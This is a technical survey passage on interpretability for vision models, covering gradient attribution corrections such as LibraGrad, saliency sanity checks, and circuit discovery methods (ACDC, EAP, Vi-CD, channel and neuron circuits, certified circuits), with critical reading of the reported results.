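Both ends of the path are activations the model produced from real inputs, and no blended image enters the network. The mixed activations between them may still be unnatural, especially because the rest of the network remains in the corrupted run. This method estimates the same effect as activation patching, whereas the pixel path divides the class score among parts of the image.

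Activation paths also take more computation than a pixel path. One set of steps along a pixel path scores every pixel, but each component needs its own activation path. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten steps for every attention head in a language model with 8 billion parameters would take about 25 GPU-days per task. A single patched run per head takes less computation than ten backward passes and gives the exact effect.

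### Why transformers distort gradients

Multiplying each input value by its gradient works well in simple networks because they behave linearly near each input. A convolutional network built from filters, averages and ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, behaves this way almost everywhere. These products and the contributions of the bias terms add up to the network's output.

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) shows how transformers break this rule. When a layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, multiplying the input by the gradient counts the result twice. For f(x) = x × x with x = 3, the output is 9, but the attribution is 3 × 6 = 18. Division can make the attribution disappear. In normalisation, the scores add up to almost zero, for the same reason that attribution patching is unreliable for the residual stream.

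LibraGrad changes the backward pass and leaves the model's predictions as they were:

- In attention, it treats the attention weights as constants, so the gradient passes only through the values they combine.
- In normalisation, it treats the standard deviation as a constant.
- In activation functions such as GELU, which multiply a value by a smooth gate, it treats the gate as a constant.
- Where two branches multiply each other, it halves the gradient through each.

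The table shows average results for seven vision transformers. The deletion test measures how much accuracy falls as the highest-scoring parts of the image are removed, and the segmentation test compares each map with the object's outline. Higher scores are better on both tests. FullGrad+ adds up maps from all layers and includes the bias terms.

| Method | Deletion: original | Deletion: corrected | Segmentation: original | Segmentation: corrected |
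|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 30.7 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| Grad-CAM+ | 39.8 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 56.5 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 67.9 |

Integrated gradients scored only 32.1 and 43.3. In theory, its attributions sum to the correct total in a transformer too, but with 50 steps they were off by 6.2 on average.

Correcting for normalisation produced most of the improvement. On the EVA2-S model, FullGrad+ scored 71.7 on the deletion test with all corrections and 48.0 with none. The score fell to 49.9 without the normalisation correction, 65.2 without the attention correction, and 71.6 without the activation function correction.

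The correction produces large gains across many methods, but Mehri and colleagues' tables contain a few exceptions to the universal improvement they claim. It lowered the deletion result for input × gradient from 25.5 to 21.6 on medical X-rays, and the segmentation result for Grad-CAM+ from 60.3 to 46.7 on DeiT3. In Izadi and colleagues' comparison, the correction raised a related method's insertion-minus-deletion score from −5.5 to 19.2 on ViT and from 12.9 to 35.8 on DeiT3. That comparison isn't fully independent, since two people who worked on LibraGrad also worked on it.

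LibraGrad is a poor substitute for attribution patching when the question is about queries and keys. Its attention correction holds the attention weights constant, so queries and keys get no credit even if they determine where a head attends. Kramár and colleagues' correction to attribution patching recomputes the attention weights to include that effect. The corrections differ because LibraGrad is meant to divide up an output, while attribution patching is meant to predict the effect of an intervention.

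### Does the map depend on the model?

A convincing saliency map may just trace the edges in a photograph. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training examples. If a map explains what a network has learned, both changes should alter it.

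Plain gradients passed the weight-randomisation test, as did Grad-CAM, which weights the last feature maps of a convolutional network by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed because it gave nearly the same maps after the weights were randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues displayed the map. A bird's outline remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, because the formula multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. When they kept the plus and minus signs, the ranking of pixels became unrelated to the original ranking almost immediately. Many published maps show only absolute values, which hide this change.

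Later work made the tests look less decisive. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomising the weights, but that the outcome also depended on how this was done. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation then passed, so the original failure depended partly on the images.

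Sturmfels and colleagues constructed a case in which a good attribution method should fail a test that compares maps from trained and untrained networks. They scattered noise across images of digits and made its brightness encode the label. A network with over 99% accuracy and an untrained one had similar maps because the useful evidence was spread across the whole image. Such tests are still useful for catching methods that ignore the model. LibraGrad also discards some gradients, so it makes sense to test it the same way, but passing wouldn't prove that a map is correct.

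### Results on newer architectures

Most of the early evidence came from convolutional networks. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 attribution methods on eight models, including convolutional networks and several kinds of transformer. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers.

On convolutional networks and most transformers, Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ were the best at placing their highest score inside the object's bounding box. They did badly on models with linear attention, which omits softmax to reduce compute. Scoring against exact object outlines showed that much of their apparent advantage came from the bounding-box test being easy. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers, gave stable maps but located objects poorly. It also worked on only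 one of the seven transformers, because the others lack the required attention from a CLS token to the whole image.

The benchmark includes AttnLRP, which changes the backward rules for transformers, but it omits LibraGrad. It therefore doesn't settle whether LibraGrad's gains extend to architectures such as those with linear attention.

### When a blank image is enough

Studying the difference between two answers, such as "zebra" and "horse", requires a matched image as the baseline, as in exact patching. A blank image would probably also change the activations more than a matched one would, which makes the gradient estimate less accurate.

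When the baseline is a matched image, a pixel map gives a score of zero to every pixel that is the same in both images. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses this deliberately for medical scans. If the baseline is a perfect healthy version of the same scan, integrated gradients gives nonzero scores only to the diseased areas. But the map can't show whether the model also relied on the healthy tissue around them. Attribution patching avoids this limitation because activations can differ even where the pixels match.

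An uninformative baseline suits broader questions, such as which regions support the answer "zebra" or which components use the image at all. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies attribution patching to a vision-language model by replacing all visual token embeddings with an average over many examples. This removes the image's content but keeps some of the embeddings' usual statistics. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the middle layers, and one of them attended to the relevant objects in questions about what was "on top of" something.

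The researcher should check that the baseline is neutral for the chosen metric. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) replaces each image patch with its average colour, which brings the model's logit difference to within 0.01 of zero. The model's output therefore favours neither answer, but the pixelated image still contains the layout and colours of the scene. A map based on this baseline can show which details separate "dog" from "cat", but may understate the importance of a region whose average colour was already useful evidence.

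## Finding circuits of connections in vision transformers

Attribution scores rank the parts of a model but don't show how those parts work together. Two attention heads may both support the answer "zebra" because the first passes information to the second, or because each contributes separately. A circuit made of connections can distinguish these cases. Researchers began automating the search for such circuits in language models in 2023, and in April 2026 Żukowska and colleagues applied the approach to vision transformers with Vi-CD. Earlier circuits in vision models consisted mainly of neurons, channels or learned features.

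### The graph of connections

The nodes of the graph are the embedded input image, the model's attention heads and MLPs, and the output class scores. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so each node has an edge to every later node that reads from the stream, however many layers away.

A node's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so a researcher can replace one term of the sum and leave the others alone. If z_u is the output of an earlier node u, and z′_u is its output in the corrupted run, then the input to a later node v is

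input(v) = Σ_u [i_uv z_u + (1 − i_uv) z′_u]

where i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Setting every i_uv to 1 gives the clean run, and setting them all to 0 gives the corrupted run.

Corrupting an edge is a narrower intervention than corrupting a component. Suppose a head sends information about stripes both to a later MLP and directly to the class scores. Corrupting the edge to the MLP changes what the MLP receives from the head, but the class scores still receive the head's clean output directly.

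Vi-CD simplifies the graph by giving all the heads in a layer one shared input node. The heads still send their outputs separately. For a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, this gives 2,041 edges:

| From | To attention inputs | To MLPs | To class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded image | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Attention heads | 792 | 936 | 144 |
| MLPs | 66 | 66 | 12 |
| Total | 870 | 1,014 | 157 |

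If each head received its input separately, the 870 edges in the first column would become 10,440, and the total would be 11,611. Separate edges for queries, keys and values would raise the total to 32,491, the usual count for GPT-2 small, a language model of the same shape. Having the heads share an input shrinks the whole graph by a factor of 5.7 compared with the 11,611-edge version. Żukowska and colleagues describe the reduction as roughly a factor of the number of heads, which is true of the edges into attention but not of the whole graph.

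With this simplification, if only one head in a layer uses the output of an earlier MLP, the circuit still keeps the connection from that MLP to all 12 heads. The graph also has one node per component, not one per token, so a circuit for "zebra" doesn't show which part of the photograph the information came from. Splitting the edges by token would give about 402,000 edges in a model with 197 tokens, and the same token position would cover different content in different photographs.

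### Deleting edges one at a time

The search itself comes from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the full graph as the candidate circuit.
2. Go to the node nearest the output and corrupt one of the edges leading into it.
3. Measure how much further this moves the output from that of the intact model.
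4. If the change is below a threshold τ, delete the edge, which then stays corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Test the node's other incoming edges in the same way, then move back to the next node.

With KL divergence as the measure, the rule for deleting edge e from the current circuit H of model G is

D_KL(G ‖ H without e) − D_KL(G ‖ H) < τ

In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. ACDC was less reliable on other tasks, where its results depended heavily on the threshold and the metric. It also tended to miss components that work against the right answer.

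Each deletion changes the conditions for the next test, which causes trouble when a model has two routes to the same result. Conmy and colleagues illustrate this with a unit that computes

output = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)

When x and y are both 1, the output is 1. Corrupting x to 0 leaves the output at 1, so ACDC deletes x. Corrupting y as well would change the output to 0, so ACDC keeps y. The resulting circuit works, but it omits the model's other route to the same output.

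### Gradient shortcuts

ACDC needs at least one forward pass for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scores all the edges with two forward passes and one backward pass. It applies the first-order estimate from attribution patching to each edge:

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

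Here L is the loss and ∇_v L is its gradient with respect to the input of v. All the edges out of u share the first factor and all the edges into v share the second, so a few passes are enough to score every edge. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

EAP agreed with hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three language tasks. But on the third, Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the effects of real patching and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). They recommend using EAP to discard most edges and ACDC to search the rest.

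*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combines EAP with integrated gradients. The resulting method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs, and five were enough in its tests. EAP-IG can find both routes in the example above, where EAP gives both edges a score of zero because the output is flat when x and y are both 1. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so with enough steps EAP-IG gives each edge a score of magnitude ½.

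Blending the clean and corrupted inputs makes more sense for images than for text. A mixture of two word embeddings doesn't correspond to any sentence. In a ViT, however, the step from pixels to patch tokens is linear, so mixing the embeddings of two photographs is equivalent to mixing their pixels. If the corrupted image is an inpainted copy of a zebra photograph, the zebra becomes more solid against an unchanged background as the blends approach the original.

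Hanna and colleagues also argued that circuit searches need a better test than overlap with earlier results. They measured faithfulness, or how well the model performs when only the circuit's edges carry clean information. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP had selected many heads but no edges into them, so those heads received only corrupted input. EAP-IG avoided this, but on the John-and-Mary task both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching scores exceeded 0.8.

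### Vi-CD on two image models

Żukowska and colleagues ran the ACDC search on a supervised ViT-B and on OpenCLIP. They used their 128 inpainted pairs per class and replaced KL divergence with the target logit difference.

They set the threshold separately for each class and model, aiming for the smallest circuit that kept over 80% of the model's performance. For the supervised ViT, the thresholds ranged from 0.0164 for miniature poodles to 0.0715 for garbage trucks. The listed thresholds cover 20 classes. Ten come from Imagenette, a subset of easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and the others are zebras, tabby cats and eight breeds of dog. An appendix states the deletion rule backwards, presumably by mistake.

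To test a circuit, they kept its edges clean, corrupted all the others and counted how many photographs the model still classified correctly. They chose accuracy because the search had already optimised the logit difference.

On the supervised ViT, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200, had near-perfect accuracy. Circuits from EAP-IG, the best gradient method, had to be about ten times larger to reach comparable accuracy, so they included a large part of the graph. Using 3, 5 or 10 blends made little difference to EAP-IG. EAP was barely better than deleting edges at random. The pattern was the same on OpenCLIP.

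All the methods used the same simplified graph, so the simplification doesn't explain the gap. But the gradient methods used a slightly different metric, the target logit alone. Their poor results may have the same causes as in language models, such as heads left without clean input and the normalisation steps that make gradients unreliable in transformers.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they compared circuits of equal size in the Pythia family of language models. In the four larger models, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%. But they note that a version of EAP-IG had the best average score on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery, so the ranking depends on the test.

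The comparison omits two stronger methods. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) optimises all edges together to learn which to keep. On GPT-2 small, its circuits were more faithful than those from earlier methods, and it scaled to a 13-billion-parameter model. Relevance patching, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses on language models, replaces the gradient in the EAP formula with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer. It might suit vision transformers, where similar corrections have greatly improved attribution maps.

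Vi-CD needs a lot of computation to achieve its accuracy. Testing each of the 2,041 edges once on 128 photographs takes about 260,000 image runs per circuit. A 24-layer ViT with 16 heads per layer would have 10,225 edges even with shared inputs.

### What the accuracy test can miss

The test for a class circuit uses only photographs of that class, so a circuit that made the model output "zebra" for every animal would score perfectly on zebras. Near-perfect accuracy therefore shows that the circuit is enough to produce the right answer, but not that it can distinguish zebras from horses.

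Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits of two classes and testing the merged circuit on photographs of both. They report that the merged circuits could distinguish the classes without further training. They also searched directly for circuits that separate two classes. Most edges in those circuits had also appeared in the individual circuits of both classes, which suggests that much of a "class circuit" is used for recognising objects in general.

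The shared background creates a second problem, because edges outside the circuit still carry any evidence from the savanna. If the savanna alone sometimes produces the right answer, raw accuracy overstates how well the circuit works.

Hanna and colleagues' measure corrects for this with the same rescaling as the normalised logit difference:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's performance, b is the model's performance on clean inputs and b′ is its performance on corrupted ones. Suppose the model labels all the original zebra photographs "zebra", along with 20% of the inpainted ones. A circuit with 90% accuracy would then have a faithfulness of (0.9 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.875. The correction should usually be small, because the inpainting procedure favours backgrounds that don't reveal the class.

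### Steering with a circuit

If a circuit really carries a behaviour, interfering with it should change that behaviour. Żukowska and colleagues tested this on typographic attacks against OpenCLIP. They found a circuit for each attack word, then weakened the signal in it as follows:

1. Record each component's output on photographs with and without the word, and scale each output to length 1.
2. Average the differences to get a direction v for each component and token.
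3. On a new image, measure how far the component's output h points along v: c = (h · v) / ‖v‖².
4. If c is positive, replace h with h − αcv, where α sets the strength.

The table shows the average results before and after steering, in per cent.

| Measure | Large text | Small text | Text on a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 39.1 → 2.8 | 39.4 → 1.6 | 39.5 → 3.1 |
| Correct on images with text | 34.7 → 50.0 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 |
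| Correct on ordinary photographs | 57.0 → 55.8 | 57.1 → 55.7 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

The large drop in successful attacks is partly due to the choice of strength, because Żukowska and colleagues report results at the strength that reduces attacks by 90%. The loss of ordinary accuracy at that strength is more informative. It was little more than one percentage point for the first two attacks, but 7.2 points for text on a border.

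Controls support the choice of edges. Steering the same number of random edges reduced accuracy by a similar amount but was much less effective against the attacks. Steering only edges outside the circuit sometimes made the attacks more successful.

A map of connections may not have been necessary. The intervention changes a component's output, so a list of the right heads and MLPs might have worked just as well. *Dyslexify* protected OpenCLIP with a list of heads, although the two studies used different tests. Żukowska and colleagues built and reported a separate circuit for each word, so it's unclear whether steering against "orange" would protect the model from "church".

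In a second experiment, Żukowska and colleagues used RoCOCO, a retrieval benchmark that inserts words such as weapon names into captions. The model must match harmless photographs with their original captions and ignore the altered ones. They steered OpenCLIP with circuits for three weapon classes. Without steering, OpenCLIP's score for retrieving altered captions was 11.68%. The table shows the score after steering at α = 0.4.

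| Weapon class | Circuit edges | Random edges |
|---|---|---|
| Assault rifle | 5.15% | 9.09% |
| Revolver | 5.69% | 9.23% |
| Rifle | 4.86% | 8.79% |

Random edges produced about 40% of the reduction that the circuits did. Average retrieval of the correct captions stayed the same or improved slightly in both conditions. The circuits contain more of the relevant signal than random edges do, but much of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the right edges.

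### Do repeated searches find the same circuit?

Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times for each class, with a new sample of 128 photographs each time. They compared the circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The similarity was usually 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of 200 edges with a similarity of 0.6 share 150 edges, and each has 50 that the other lacks. Two random selections of that size would have a similarity of about 0.05, so the search finds something consistent.

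A stable core of 34.5% of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs. This percentage presumably includes only edges selected in at least one run. Edges from attention heads to later attention inputs or MLPs, which make up 1,728 of the 2,041 possible edges, were the least stable, and most of them appeared in fewer than half of the runs.

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy. They think a model has several overlapping ways to recognise a zebra, and each search finds one of them. This is plausible because ACDC deletes one of a unit's two inputs when either is sufficient. But redundancy alone wouldn't make the results vary, since a search that tested the edges in the same order on the same photographs would delete the same input every time. Something else must differ between searches, such as the sample of photographs, which can move an edge's effect across the threshold.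 One different deletion can then change the results of later tests.

Even without redundancy, sampling noise could also explain some of the variation if many edges have tiny effects close to the threshold. Circuits became more similar as the sample grew from 8 to 128 photographs, which fits this explanation.

A language study by Bayat Makou and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. They gave Pythia models a copying task in which the model must produce D after seeing a sequence like "A B C D … A B C". The tokens came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common words, or from a mixture. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five models, which produced 75 circuits.

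Circuits from the same band had an average similarity of 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. They were slightly more similar to each other than to circuits from other bands. Functional tests gave no reliable evidence that the model handles rare words by a separate mechanism, though the difference in similarity could easily have led a researcher to that conclusion. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. Circuits from one search had almost the same accuracy when tested on another search's data from the same band.

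The circuits still needed some of the edges that varied between conditions. The edges found in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model, but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. A single search couldn't show which of the varying edges were replaceable.

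This makes the redundancy explanation more credible for vision transformers but doesn't confirm it, because a ViT might have more or less redundancy than a language model. The equivalent experiment would run the ViT with only its stable core and then add the less stable edges in groups. If the core alone were enough, the remaining edges would probably be noise. Until that experiment is done, a circuit from one search is best treated as one of several possible answers. Keeping only the edges that most searches find is a simple improvement that raised accuracy by about five percentage points in the Pythia study.

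The same caution applies to comparisons between classes. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for Pembroke corgis shared more edges with the one for Cardigan corgis than with those for revolvers or tench, a kind of fish. Żukowska and colleagues conclude that the model reuses pathways for related classes. This is plausible, but the thresholds could contribute to the pattern. The corgis and poodles all had a threshold of 0.000457, while tench had one of 0.001. A higher threshold generally gives a smaller circuit, and two circuits of different sizes can't have a Jaccard similarity close to 1.

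Overlap between two circuits also doesn't reliably show that they function alike. Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuit for naming a capital's country with its circuit for naming a word's category, and found a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Running the Pembroke circuit on photographs of Cardigans, and the Cardigan circuit on photographs of Pembrokes, would test more directly whether the model uses the same mechanism for both breeds.

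### Other edge-based work on images

Vi-CD appears to have no independent replication yet, and related work mostly concerns other kinds of model. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) takes a method that learns circuits by optimisation and extends it to speech models, which also take continuous input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies Gemma-3-4B, which turns an image into 4,096 patch tokens and pools them into 256 for its language model. Each pooled token covers 16 image patches on average, which limits how precisely a circuit in the language model can locate visual evidence.

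The need for matched pairs remains an obstacle for all methods that compare clean and corrupted runs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that these pairs are much harder to construct for natural inputs than for sentences built from a template, and looks for methods that don't need them. Vi-CD could use an existing set of inpainted photographs, but few other questions about images have such a set.

EAP also performed poorly in a vision-language model that locates objects. *Readout is not Recovery* (2026) used images with 40% of their content hidden and scored edges with EAP by their effect on the tokens that state an object's coordinates. Removing the highest-scoring edges lowered the detection score by a further 0.063, less than the 0.134 drop from removing random edges. EAP selected edges specific to the coordinate tokens but missed much of what the model needed to detect a partly hidden object.

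## Finding circuits of neurons, channels and learned features

Circuit research began with image models. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues traced by hand how InceptionV1, the convolutional network also called GoogLeNet, detects cars. They found a channel that responds to cars, and its three strongest inputs from the previous layer were channels for windows, wheels and car bodies. Convolutional networks have no attention heads, so automated versions of this search have mostly used channels as the circuit's nodes. In transformers, researchers have also built circuits from MLP neurons and from features that a second network learns.

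### Channels and the edges between them

A convolutional layer computes each output channel d from all its input channels s:

output_d = Σ_s (K_ds ∗ input_s) + b_d

K_ds is a kernel, a small grid of weights that slides across the map of channel s, and b_d is a constant. The network uses the same kernel at every location, so a graph of channels needs only one edge per kernel, however large the image is.

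A transformer's residual stream gives each component a direct connection to every later one. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, each layer receives only the previous layer's output. ResNets add each block's output to a running sum, but the sum changes width. In ResNet-101 it grows from 256 channels to 512, 1,024 and 2,048, so no single stream runs through the whole network. Most channel circuits therefore connect only neighbouring layers.

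There are several ways to measure the strength of an edge:

| Measure | How it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Size of the kernel | The source channel may be inactive on the images of interest |
| Co-activation | How often both channels respond to the same images | Both may depend on a third channel |
| Weights and activation | Size of the kernel times the source's activity | Other inputs may cancel the contribution |
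| Gradient and activation | Effect of a small change in the source, times its activity | The gradient may be zero although a large change would matter |

Suppose a car channel receives input from channel A with weight 2 and from channel B with weight 0.5. On one photograph, A's activation is 0 and B's is 6, so A contributes 0 and B contributes 3, even though A has the larger weight. If the other inputs add −10, the total is −7, which ReLU turns into 0. The gradient of the car channel's output is then zero with respect to both A and B.

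*EXP-CAM* (2025) offers two of these measures. One combines the kernel with the source channel's energy (the square root of its summed squared activations), and the other scales the kernel by the gradient at the destination.

### Tracing a car detector automatically

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, automated the search with a method called Cross-Layer Attribution (CLA). It needs only some example images of a concept and the number of channels, k, to keep in each layer:

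1. For each image, score every pair of channels m and n in neighbouring layers by |a_m| × ∂‖n‖/∂a_m, where a_m is the activation of m and ‖n‖ is the overall size of the map of n. Average the scores over the images.
2. In the first layer, choose the k channels with the highest total scores towards the next layer.
3. In each later layer, choose the k channels with the highest total scores from those already chosen in the layer before.
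4. Sweep backwards and forwards through the layers, choosing again each time, until the circuit stops changing.

Using 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, with k = 5, CLA found all four channels in Olah's car circuit and other channels that respond to cars.

Rajaram and colleagues then built CatFish, a dataset in which they knew the intermediate concepts. Each image shows two ImageNet photographs side by side on a plain background, and the label names both, as in "tabby-pajama". They fine-tuned InceptionV1 on the 20 combinations and used CLA to find a circuit for each single concept from 25 images. To test a circuit, they set its channels in one layer to zero and let only its channels in the next layer receive the change.

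Cutting the tabby circuit should lower accuracy only on the classes that include a tabby. Cutting circuits chosen at random or by weight had almost no effect. Choosing the most active channels had more effect, and choosing with CLA had by far the most. Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly, presumably because the model stopped choosing tabby classes by mistake. With the sports-car circuit cut, the model divided its answers for a sports car with a loafer about equally among all the classes containing loafers. This is good evidence that the circuit represented "sports car", although the dataset makes the concepts unusually easy to separate.

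Rajaram and colleagues' last test was a typographic attack on CLIP, in which the model had to name the colour of a traffic light with the name of the other colour written across the image. CLA used 50 images to find a circuit for the text. Removing that circuit cut only 6% of the edges in one layer and raised accuracy from 3% to 87%. Guessing between red and green would give 50%, so CLIP must still have been able to detect the colour of the lights. But they tried several layers and circuit sizes, and they don't report accuracy on unrelated images, so the effect on the rest of the model is unclear.

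CLA requires every circuit to have a fixed number of channels in each layer, which Rajaram and colleagues consider its main limitation.

### How a network computes one channel

Two years earlier, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, had asked which kernels a network needs to compute one particular channel. They scored each kernel by

score = average over locations of |a × ∂f/∂a|

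where a is the kernel's own output and f is the target channel's activation. They kept the highest-scoring kernels and set the rest to zero without retraining. To measure success, they correlated the channel's activations before and after pruning on 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

For one channel in AlexNet's third layer, 13 of 12,864 kernels were enough to produce activations that correlated highly with the originals. This circuit was small enough to draw in full, and it mostly detected a magenta dot to the right of the centre. Judging from a synthetic image that strongly activated the channel, it had seemed to detect something much more complicated. Other channels needed far more kernels. Choosing kernels by gradient score also worked better than choosing them by size across AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18. A weakness of the test is that correlation ignores scale, so a circuit that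 halves every activation still gets a perfect score.

The method can also separate concepts that share a channel. In a version of AlexNet with extra training to make its connections sparse, one channel in the last convolutional layer responded to both terriers' faces and metal cylinders. Hamblin and colleagues pruned the network once to preserve the channel's response to terriers and once to preserve its response to cylinders. Each circuit kept the response it was pruned to preserve and lost the other one. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels but differed in later layers. When the researchers instead split the same images into two random halves, the circuits were nearly identical, so it is unlikely that the separation came from the pruning itself.

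A channel that seems to have one meaning can still depend on largely separate circuits. In a circle detector, the circuits for arcs at different angles shared less than 10% of their kernels. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) extends this circuit analysis from single channels to output categories.

### One neuron per layer in a vision transformer

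Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, looked for much smaller circuits. Their "neuron path" contains one MLP neuron from each layer, where a neuron is one of the values between the MLP's two linear steps. The search starts at the first layer and adds whichever neuron gives the highest joint score:

score = Σ_n w_n ∫₀¹ Σ_l [∂F(αw)/∂w_l] dα

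F is the probability of the correct class, and w_n is the activation of the path's neuron in layer n. The formula resembles integrated gradients, but it multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradients of all the neurons in the path, not just its own. The score therefore doesn't measure how much the path changes the probability. The average score for ViT-L/32 was 1.0086, although a probability can't change by more than 1.

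Interventions give clearer evidence. The table shows how accuracy changed when Wang and colleagues set each image's path to zero or doubled it. The rival method, Influence Pattern, also chooses one neuron per layer. MAE is a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images.

| Model | Zeroed: neuron path | Zeroed: rival | Doubled: neuron path | Doubled: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | −2.40% | −0.50% | +2.04% | +0.46% |
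| ViT-B/32 | −3.81% | −1.24% | +3.06% | +0.83% |
| ViT-L/32 | −5.28% | −1.41% | +5.02% | +1.12% |
| MAE-B/16 | −26.50% | −15.67% | +7.28% | +4.15% |

These are large effects for 12 neurons out of about 37,000 in a Base-size model. However, the search uses the correct label to choose neurons that support it, so we should expect doubling them to help. The gain doesn't mean the method could improve a classifier on unlabeled images.

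The paths for similar classes tended to include similar neurons, which suggests that the paths contain some information about meaning. But the term "path" overstates what the score shows, because the score measures the neurons' joint effect on the answer and doesn't test whether the neuron in one layer influences the neuron in the next. The score also leaves out attention, which Wang and colleagues list as future work.

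### What a certified circuit guarantees

All these searches start from a sample of images, and a different sample can produce a different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, point to work by Méloux and colleagues, who found that EAP-IG's circuits changed markedly when they paraphrased the prompts. To control this variation, Anani and colleagues adapt a technique called randomised smoothing. It can be added to any circuit search:

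1. Take 50 photographs of a class and delete each with probability 0.6, which leaves about 20.
2. Run the search on the remaining photographs and record which channels it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
4. Include a channel if its probability of selection is reliably above 0.95, and exclude it if its probability of being left out is. Otherwise, abstain, which also leaves the channel out of the circuit.

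If τ is the threshold and p is the deletion probability, the guarantee covers

r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

changes to the set of photographs. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the fraction is 1.17, so r = 1. The guarantee therefore covers adding, removing or replacing a single photograph, with 99.9% confidence.

A photograph can affect only the 40% of samples that include it. Replacing it can therefore lower a channel's selection probability from 0.95 to 0.55 at worst, so a majority vote would still select the channel.

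But 0.55 isn't enough to stay in the circuit. Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as provably unchanged, but their proof covers only the majority decision. A channel could still move from "include" to "abstain", or the reverse. Stability also doesn't make a circuit correct, since a search that always chose the same irrelevant channels would pass easily.

Repeating the whole procedure with different random seeds produced very similar circuits, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.973 on ResNet-101. The method takes only 2.4 times as long as a single search because it can reuse each photograph's scores. A guarantee that covers more changes needs more data. With 1,000 photographs per class, the guarantee could cover 59 changes, and the resulting circuits still scored better than ordinary ones.

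The accuracy results need more caution. The table compares the full ResNet-101 with class circuits, for which Anani and colleagues set all channels outside the circuit to zero.

| Test images | Whole model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A (natural photographs that fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred photographs) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
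| ImageNet-O (objects from outside the 1,000 classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% |

The certified circuits are also smaller, with 34% of the channels on ImageNet compared with 70% for the ordinary ones. Anani and colleagues conclude that certification removes unstable channels that respond to misleading cues. However, they tested each circuit only on images assigned to its own class, which is the same gap as in the test of Vi-CD's class circuits. A faithful circuit should also fail where the model fails, but the certified circuits are right on 94% of the ImageNet-A images, compared with 7% for the model. The objects in ImageNet-O belong to none of the classes, so the circuits' 98% there can't mean that they recognised the objects correctly. A strong bias towards each circuit's own class would explain all four rows.

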